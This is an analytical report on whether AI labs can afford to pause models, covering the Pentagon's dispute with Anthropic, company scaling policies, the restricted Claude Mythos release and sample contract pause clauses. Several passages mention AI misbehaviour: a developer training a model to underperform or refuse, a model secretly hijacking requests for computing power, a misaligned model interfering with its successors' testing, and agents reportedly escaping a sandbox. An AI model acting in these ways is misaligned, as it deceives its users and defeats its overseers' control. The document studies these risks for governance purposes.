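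## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Most customers accept Anthropic's standard terms or buy elsewhere. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make the company drop two safety limits from its contract. Anthropic kept the limits and lost the customer. The government then took measures far beyond those available to a private customer.

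### From a contract to a ban

In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the mostly undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used a version of Claude made for national security work since March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

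Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its promise.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services, and the dispute then escalated quickly:

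- **February 24:** Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new wording.
- **February 26:** Dario Amodei publicly refused.
- **February 27:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both allowed up to six months for the Pentagon to switch.
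- **March 4:** Anthropic received formal notice that the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. That week, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its products removed within 180 days.
- **March 9:** Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws.

The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It had another supplier within hours of the February 27 announcements, when OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, as WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports.

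### Contract remedies and state powers

The Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic if it disliked the company's terms. Anthropic did not dispute this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the government had only stopped buying, Anthropic would have lost at most the rest of a $200 million agreement, at a time when it earned about $200 million a day (third quarter of 2026).

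The other measures used powers that only a government has.

| Measure | Type | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contracts and choosing another supplier | Contract remedy | Anthropic accepts the Pentagon's right to do this |
| Ban on use by all federal agencies | State power | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | State power | Ruled unlawful in August |
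| Designation under a procurement law for national security systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | State power | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | State power | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Compelled supply under the Defense Production Act | State power | Threatened in February, not used |

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Hegseth warned that he might use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits. Because the government did not do so, neither court had to decide whether the act can override a supplier's usage policy. Lin treated the threat as evidence against the designation, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and not a danger to it.

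An order to supply is worse than a ban for a lab that wants to pause. A ban costs the lab money, but an order to supply could keep a model running after the lab has decided it is dangerous. The government demanded some continued supply even while banning Anthropic, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the six-month transition. A lab that withdrew a model from the military overnight could therefore expect a harsh response.

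### The case for each side

The government argues that elected leaders and their officers answer for how the military acts within the laws Congress writes on surveillance and the use of force. In its view, a supplier that forbids lawful uses adds rules that no voter approved. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception, which there might be no time to do during an attack.

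The government also argued that it could not trust the product. A buyer can't fully inspect what training has done to a model, and a developer that objects to a use could train the next version to refuse it or to perform badly. The Pentagon might discover this only during an operation. Testing the current model offers limited reassurance because a new one will soon replace it. Judge Gregory Katsas made this point at a May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

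Anthropic argued that a developer knows best where its product fails. It had concluded from its tests that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it did not consider legality a sufficient standard, because AI allows forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. A model could also collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

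Anthropic denied that its limits amounted to a veto over operations. The limits were narrow and known in advance, and the Pentagon had worked under them while granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. The company also presented unrebutted evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

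The accountability argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weak reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. The contract wording would not have resolved the concern about trust. Government lawyers wrote that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, and they conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models. Anthropic's answer is also incomplete, because tests can miss behaviour that a developer has deliberately hidden.

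### Two courts, two results

Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the procurement law. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, to say "I think we are very close here" about a new contract. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

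The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the 2018 act and reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach" in May.

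Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider bans.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on a small sample, three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for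 relying on a dictionary for key parts of their reading of the act when Congress's own words point to different threats.

If the September ruling stands, it could make safety terms riskier for any lab that sells to the military. The Pentagon had to prove only that its fear of tampering was reasonable, not that Anthropic had tampered with a model. A lab's contractual right to switch off or alter a model gives the Pentagon a more concrete reason for that fear.

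Clear contract wording might help, since openly using an agreed right is different from secret manipulation. But Katsas described the danger as a model failing to perform functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary", which leaves much of the interpretation of the contract to the customer.

### What the dispute cost

In court papers, Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these forecasts while seeking relief from the court, and Lin's injunction in March prevented much of what they predicted from being tested.

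The documented losses are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Any lost sales are hard to see in the company's accounts because its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, but that growth doesn't show that Anthropic could have absorbed the full bans as easily.

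Anthropic still considered the dispute a serious risk in October. In its S-1, the company warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. If those protections included guaranteed access to a model, withdrawing it later would be more expensive.

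### Federal procurement clauses

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a standard AI clause on March 6. The draft would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. Under the draft, a usage policy like Anthropic's would have had no effect.

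The word "irrevocable" could also have limited a vendor's right to withdraw a model, though a licence to use software does not necessarily oblige the vendor to keep servers running. The term would have mattered most where the government or its contractor already had a copy of the model.

After industry objections, GSA published a revised draft in June that focused on protecting government data. It capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

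GSA then adopted a final version ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) describes the clause as combining notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests that the buyer can run.

These terms restrict how a vendor changes a model, but requiring notice doesn't prohibit withdrawal. They suit a planned retirement much better than an emergency. A lab that withdraws a dangerous model immediately can't give advance notice, and it can't offer the successor if it is withholding that too. Unless the terms make an exception for emergencies, the lab might have to choose between breaching them and leaving the model in use.

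The Pentagon's "any lawful use" wording limits a vendor's say over what the military does with a model it already has, but doesn't by itself oblige the vendor to keep that model available or to deliver the next one. A lab could accept the wording and still withhold a new model, unless another term promised it.

### Refusing a use and halting a model

Under the two limits, the Pentagon could still use Claude for almost everything else. A pause in which Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone would end those uses too, but it would give the military less reason to accuse the company of judging military policy. The government might therefore object less on principle and more because of the disruption.

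The August ruling might also protect a pausing lab less than it protected Anthropic. Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so a lab that withdrew a model without criticising anyone would have a weaker claim of retaliation if the government then penalised it.

Anthropic also has less control over models on Pentagon systems than over those it runs for ordinary customers. It can't shut down a deployed copy, so withdrawing one would require the Pentagon's cooperation, but it can withhold a new model on its own. If Anthropic stopped training new models, the Pentagon could keep using its existing copies, and the pause would affect it only when it needed a replacement.

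## Company rules that permit a delay, and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic and OpenAI both have written rules on who may decide to hold back a dangerous model. A company that pauses under its rules still has the same obligations to any cloud provider, lender or customer that never agreed to them.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own protections. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the right protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic itself used softer wording, writing that the levels "implicitly" required it to pause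 training temporarily. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research.

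Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, still commits the company to a delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
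- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is also when pausing alone would probably lose Anthropic the most customers. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It has therefore given up most of its duty to pause, though it explained in an April update that it remains free to do so whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026).

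In its amended filing of November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the part of the definition of a highly capable model that concerns the speed of progress. The test is whether AI advances as much in one year as it would normally advance in two, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic based its conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

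Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to stop only if the company is also clearly ahead or all its serious competitors are careful. It is hard to argue that Anthropic is clearly ahead after a third quarter in which, by Mowshowitz's account, it struggled against OpenAI.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans based on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

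This extra approval is required only to go ahead, so under the policy Dario Amodei can pause without anyone's permission. It is less clear who could impose a pause on him. The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't say what happens if the officer and Amodei disagree. The board can normally replace a chief executive, but that is a slow and drastic way to delay one model.

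The Trust's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. Directors chosen by the Trust first became a majority on April 14, 2026. Since late April, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The published policy doesn't let the trustees order a halt themselves, but they can refuse to approve certain risk reports or choose stricter directors.

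Anthropic gives its founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust is a stronger check on outside investors than on founders who want to release a model.

Few outsiders could force Anthropic to respect the Trust's powers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that a shareholder or group can sue to enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the case. The 10% is calculated without the founders' special share. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so a stake of that size would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google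 own large stakes, but mostly in non-voting shares, which presumably don't count. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, and shareholders keep any other legal remedies they have.

Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation also do little to help someone who wants to force a pause. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the duty to balance interests leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide what counts as benefiting society. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that the board could fire the chief executive, even if it expected shareholders to lose heavily, and win in court just by showing that it had considered their interests through a reasonable process. But the same leeway protects a board that considers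 a pause and decides against it.

According to Sharma's summary of Anthropic's S-1, the company tells investors that safety assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use. Its Frontier Red Team tests each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers, and a board committee on safety and risk helps with oversight. Disclosing the possible delays and restrictions makes it harder for shareholders to complain later that they weren't warned. The summary doesn't mention that Anthropic might stop training.

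### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

A competitor's progress, rather than a danger in one of OpenAI's own models, triggers this promise. OpenAI also decides whether the competitor shares its values. If OpenAI kept the promise, its most useful contribution might be its computing capacity. But it would still owe rent on the machines, and its suppliers might have to consent before another lab could use them.

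The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's scaling policy. The April 2025 version requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, so the framework can in principle delay training. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly.

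OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general are harder to revise. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities such as its nonprofit parent, set conditions for not opposing the change. Under those conditions, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, whereas Anthropic's directors must balance their company's mission with those interests.

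OpenAI can't cancel these conditions by posting a new version on its website, because it agreed to them with state officials. But the committee doesn't have to use its power to halt, which explicitly covers releases. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it might be able to demand a stop to training as a safety measure, but this is less certain.

| Who | Power over a pause | Main limit |
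|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer | Decide on development and deployment | No published procedure if they disagree |
| Anthropic's board | Must approve some risk reports; can replace the chief executive | Slow for a single release |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors; must approve some risk reports | Cannot itself order a halt under the policy |
| OpenAI's chief executive | Decides after internal advice | The board can reverse the decision |
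| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Power over training is less clear |

### Why the authority to pause doesn't cancel a contract

A supplier doesn't normally have to consider who inside a company made a decision. If OpenAI's committee halts a release, or Anthropic's board stops a training run, the supplier will treat it as the company's own choice and send the usual invoice. A lab would probably fail if it argued that an independent committee is beyond management's control, because the committee belongs to the same group of companies and exists to make such decisions. The argument that a decision was beyond management's control also failed for the chrome company that closed its plant because of the cost of treating waste.

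An attorney general's lawsuit to enforce the 2025 conditions would look more like a government order. But OpenAI accepted those conditions before it signed its Cerebras contract that December, so a court could ask why the contract didn't provide for a halt.

Anthropic's scaling officer must review major contracts for consistency with the scaling policy before anyone signs them. Anthropic's example is a deployment partnership, where a partner might demand access to a model that the policy would restrict. A long computing contract with a minimum payment would probably pass the review, because it doesn't forbid a pause and the policy has rarely required one since February. The officer could still ask how long Anthropic could afford to pause under each new contract, but the policy doesn't require that.

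Sharma proposes that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills and customer obligations that would continue. He also wants anyone who overrides a pause to put their name and reasons on record before the release. If boards asked for the same analysis before signing a supply contract, they could still change its terms.

### What Anthropic would do alone and what only jointly

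On June 4, 2026, three days after confidentially filing its draft S-1, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) quotes the company's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic did not announce a pause of its own.

In July, Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the lab employees' call for an international capacity to pace AI development. Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement for outside evaluators.

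Mowshowitz reads the October S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. An evaluator costs little and doesn't interrupt a contract. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and set out voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so the company may now do somewhat more alone than Mowshowitz found in October.

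Anthropic also has a commercial reason not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the core business plan in the S-1 as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that tells investors this can still withhold a finished model, but it would find it much harder to justify stopping research on the next one.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

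In early April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to only roughly fifty organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic wanted the partners to repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. No government ordered the restriction, so this was a pause in the strict sense.

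*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post that summarises Anthropic's May update, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities and that Anthropic believed no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release models of this class widely. By June the programme had grown to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. The public waited about two months for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters on June 9.

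Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, and Rijo reports a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million. Anthropic spent about $5.5 billion on computing that quarter, and restricting Mythos did not reduce this spending.

Restricting the release cost Anthropic up to $100 million in usage credits promised to partners and $4 million given to open-source security groups, together about 1% of second-quarter revenue. The larger cost was lost sales, which nobody outside the company can measure. Buntz gives the price for partners as $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Claude Opus. If a general release would have added a tenth to second-quarter revenue, Anthropic gave up about $1.2 billion, more than its operating profit.

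The true figure may be much lower, because Anthropic was short of computers. Any machine running Mythos for the public would have been unavailable to customers of its other models. The shortage kept the machines busy during the restriction and gave Anthropic a business reason to limit access to an expensive model. The episode shows that Anthropic can withhold a model for two months and prosper, but it isn't clear evidence of how much money the company would give up for safety.

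Anthropic's partners also had little reason to object. Its standard customer terms do not guarantee any particular model, and no published contract required it to release Mythos. Anthropic named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom among its launch partners, so the suppliers that might have complained about a delay had access to the model. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the restriction became a selling point because it made Anthropic look trustworthy to businesses. Between February and late May, investors raised their valuation of the company from $380 billion to $965 billion, though its rapid growth explains much of the increase.

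Anthropic kept developing models throughout the two months and had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ready by June. If it had stopped training, those releases would probably have come later. Research and training probably used about three-quarters of its computing capacity, so machines costing nearly $3 billion over the two months would have stood idle unless Anthropic found other work for them.

Anthropic also owed less in April 2026, because its minimum commitments to its three main cloud suppliers were only starting or had not yet begun. It could comfortably withhold a model then, but might find this harder in 2028, when it will owe several times as much each quarter.

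Restricting who can buy access to a model also does not address risks inside the company. Anthropic's staff can use a withheld model to help build its successor. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Under the scaling policy, Anthropic must report on the risks of some models it uses only internally, because a misaligned model could interfere with how the company trains and tests later ones. A pause meant to address that danger would have to stop the internal use or the training, and Anthropic has never tested its contracts with such a pause.

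### Promises the companies can revise

Critics object that these rules bind a company only until it changes them. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, but doesn't need the Trust's consent. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it could relax a rule and release a model under the new version on the same day.

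Anthropic's record partly supports this criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments with the February revision. In a second essay on the revision, Mowshowitz objects that the policy now requires nothing before a release. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a prediction market on whether the policy would ever lead Anthropic to pause. The probability fell from about a third to about 2% as the company revised the policy. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds no clear account of how Anthropic would ever decide to stop scaling up its models.

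Anthropic replies that a promise it couldn't sensibly keep was worth little. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI largely accepted this and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection, but warned that other companies had copied the original policy and might now weaken theirs. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that voluntary measures don't have to be ironclad to be useful, because lawmakers can more easily require a safeguard if companies widely adopt it.

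Karnofsky and the critics can both be right, because he is arguing about the policy's influence on other companies and on legislation, while they are asking whether Anthropic would stop when stopping is expensive. The revision made a practical difference to the critics' question. Before February, Anthropic could have told a supplier that Anthropic's own rules might force a pause and that the contract had to allow for one. A supplier can now answer that the policy seldom requires a pause.

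Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that race and was preparing to go public. He wants regulation to change the incentives. A legal duty to pause would also give a lab a stronger position under its contracts than its own policy can.

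## How a safety pause clause could be written

A lab that wants relief from its contracts during a pause has to negotiate for it before signing, unless a law requires the pause. No AI supply contract that has become public lets a lab postpone payments because it has paused for safety reasons, though some terms in AI contracts come close. Other industries have solved parts of this problem.

### Precedents in other industries

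Drug licences are the closest match for a clause triggered by safety concerns. A company developing a drug under licence often has the right to suspend the work or end the licence quickly if it reasonably believes that the drug poses an unacceptable risk to patients. It doesn't have to show that the other side broke the contract or wait for a regulator to order a stop. The company usually pays for the licence in stages as the drug passes trials and reaches the market, so if it stops early, it doesn't owe the later payments.

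A data centre owner would find such a clause harder to accept. Both parties to a drug licence could face lawsuits if the drug harms patients, so both gain from stopping. The data centre owner has much less to lose if its tenant's model turns out to be dangerous, and it may have borrowed heavily to build the site.

To soften the payments a lab makes during a pause, the contract could credit them toward later use, much as the gas buyer in *Prenalta* had five years to collect its prepaid gas. Unlike gas, computing hardware becomes outdated, and an hour on a 2026 chip will be worth much less in 2031. The lab should ask for credit in dollars, which it can spend on whatever machines the supplier then offers. The supplier would probably limit how fast the lab can use the credit. If the lab had $3 billion of credit and could apply it to 10% of each later $1 billion monthly bill, it would need 30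 months to spend it all.

Change-in-law clauses suit a pause that a government orders. They typically require the affected party to give notice and limit the disruption, and they then adjust the price or deadlines. But the US government has often influenced AI releases without changing the law. Perez notes that an executive order of June 2026 did not authorise mandatory approval of new models, and that OpenAI delayed GPT 5.6 under voluntary agreements. A clause limited to binding rules would not cover that delay. The parties could extend the clause to written government requests, provided the lab discloses its contacts with the agency so that it can't secretly solicit a request.

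Medical trials have a procedure for restarting after a pause. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused COVID-19 trials after participants fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could stop a trial before anyone knew whether the treatment had caused the illness. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, stay paused or continue slowly with more tests. Regulators reviewed its advice. One AstraZeneca trial needed approval from regulators in five countries before it could continue.

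### Sample terms for a computing contract

A lab with a take-or-pay contract can already leave its machines idle, so it needs no permission to pause. A safety clause would mainly change who pays for the pause, and when. All the sample wording in the table below is proposed, and the last column gives the closest publicly known term from an AI contract. A real contract would also have to define the capitalised words.

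| Part | Sample wording (proposal) | Closest existing term |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Customer may declare a Safety Pause if it reasonably believes that training or running a Model creates a serious risk of mass casualties, major damage or loss of human control. | Anthropic may suspend customers over "a risk to" its own services |
| Evidence | Within five business days, the Customer shall give the Reviewer the test results or incident reports behind its decision. | None public |
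| Decision-maker | Any Safety Officer may declare a Safety Pause. The Reviewer decides only whether the Customer qualifies for payment relief. | None public in a supply contract |
| Scope | The Customer shall stop the work that creates the risk and shall not move that work to another supplier. | Anthropic may suspend all or part of its service to customers |
| Notice | A Safety Pause begins when the Customer notifies the Supplier. Payment relief begins 14 days later. | Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
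| Payments | The Customer may defer up to three monthly payments. Each falls due five years after its original date, with 9% annual interest, compounded yearly. | Anthropic can cover rent to Broadcom with notes, normally at 9% |
| Resale | The Supplier shall try to resell idle Capacity and shall credit 80% of the net proceeds to the Customer. No buyer may use it to train a Model above the Threshold. | Cerebras may not sell certain products to OpenAI's named competitors |
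| Milestones | A revenue test shall replace any quarter affected by a Safety Pause with the average of the three nearest unaffected quarters. | None public |
| Restart | The Customer may restart once the Reviewer confirms that it has completed the tests listed in its notice. Payment relief ends after three monthly payments in any case. | Anthropic must restore customers' access once the cause of a suspension is gone |
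| Disputes | An arbitrator may reverse payment relief but may not order the Customer to restart. | Anthropic's standard customer terms provide for informal talks, then arbitration |

### Trigger, evidence and decision-maker

The parties could list specific triggers or agree on a general standard. O'Brien and colleagues suggest one such trigger, clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a new and dangerous pathogen. A list makes disputes less likely but leaves out dangers that nobody foresaw when signing. The sample wording therefore uses a general standard, and the parties could add a list of events that always meet it.

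Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a limit on the computing power used in training as the main trigger for a government-imposed pause. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities can miss unknown kinds of failure, whereas anyone can measure computing power objectively. A supplier could also check such a limit fairly easily.

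In a commercial contract, though, this trigger would give the lab payment relief for every sufficiently large training run, dangerous or not. A computing limit works better for deciding which models the clause covers, including those a new tenant may not train on the idle machines. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that better algorithms will make any fixed limit outdated, so they want experts to revise it regularly. The limit in a five-year supply contract would need the same revision.

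Suppliers will worry that a lab could disguise weak demand as a safety concern. For example, a lab that rented too many machines and had disappointing sales might claim to have found a danger. The sample clause makes this less attractive because the lab still has to pay eventually, with interest. It also has to show its evidence to an outsider and can't move the work to a cheaper supplier.

A lab in financial trouble would still be tempted to use the clause as a way to borrow below the market rate. If lenders would charge it 15% and the clause sets 9%, deferring $3 billion for five years saves it about $1.4 billion by the end. The supplier could ask for the market rate at the time of the pause, but then a pause made for real safety reasons would be most expensive when the lab is short of cash. Limiting how often the lab can use the clause is probably a better safeguard.

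The evidence should go to an independent reviewer because the supplier may be a competitor. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop their own models, and a report on a dangerous ability could help them reproduce it. The reviewer would tell the supplier only whether the evidence could reasonably support the lab's decision.

The clause should let several people declare a pause. O'Brien and colleagues compare this kind of shared authority to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop it. In one of their scenarios, a model secretly hijacks customers' requests overnight to get more computing power, and the head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep. If the contract recognised only a decision by the chief executive, the supplier could argue that the pause had not yet begun.

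### Scope, notice and idle machines

A pause can be partial. O'Brien and colleagues describe several responses for a deployed model, including blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests, removing a feature and shutting the model down fully. A later paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that developers can combine these measures and should set thresholds for them in advance.

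The payments a lab can defer should match the share of computing it pauses. If a lab uses 40% of a $1 billion monthly contract for training and pauses only training, it should be able to defer $400 million a month. But if using the idle machines ends the deferral, the lab has a reason to leave them switched off. The parties could avoid this by letting the lab run safety tests on those machines during the pause without losing the deferral.

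Labs sometimes stop training after an incident. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment. The sample clause gives relief only after the first 14 days of a pause, a wait that works like the excess on an insurance policy. The lab pays for those days itself however long the pause lasts, so it gains little by stretching a short stop.

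Resale can greatly reduce the cost of a longer pause. Suppose a lab stops using a whole $1 billion-a-month site for three months, and the supplier finds a tenant after one month at 80% of the price. The tenant pays $1.6 billion over the remaining two months. If the lab gets a credit for 80% of that, or $1.28 billion, the supplier keeps $320 million, which gives it a reason to look for a tenant.

However, the ban on training large models excludes other AI labs, which are the most likely tenants. A short pause also makes resale harder, because few tenants want a data centre for two months. The lab has to decide early whether to keep the machines ready for a restart or release them for longer.

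### Milestones

The lab's investors have to agree to any change in their targets, so a clause in the supply contract won't help with those unless the supplier is also the investor. Simply moving a deadline may not help either.

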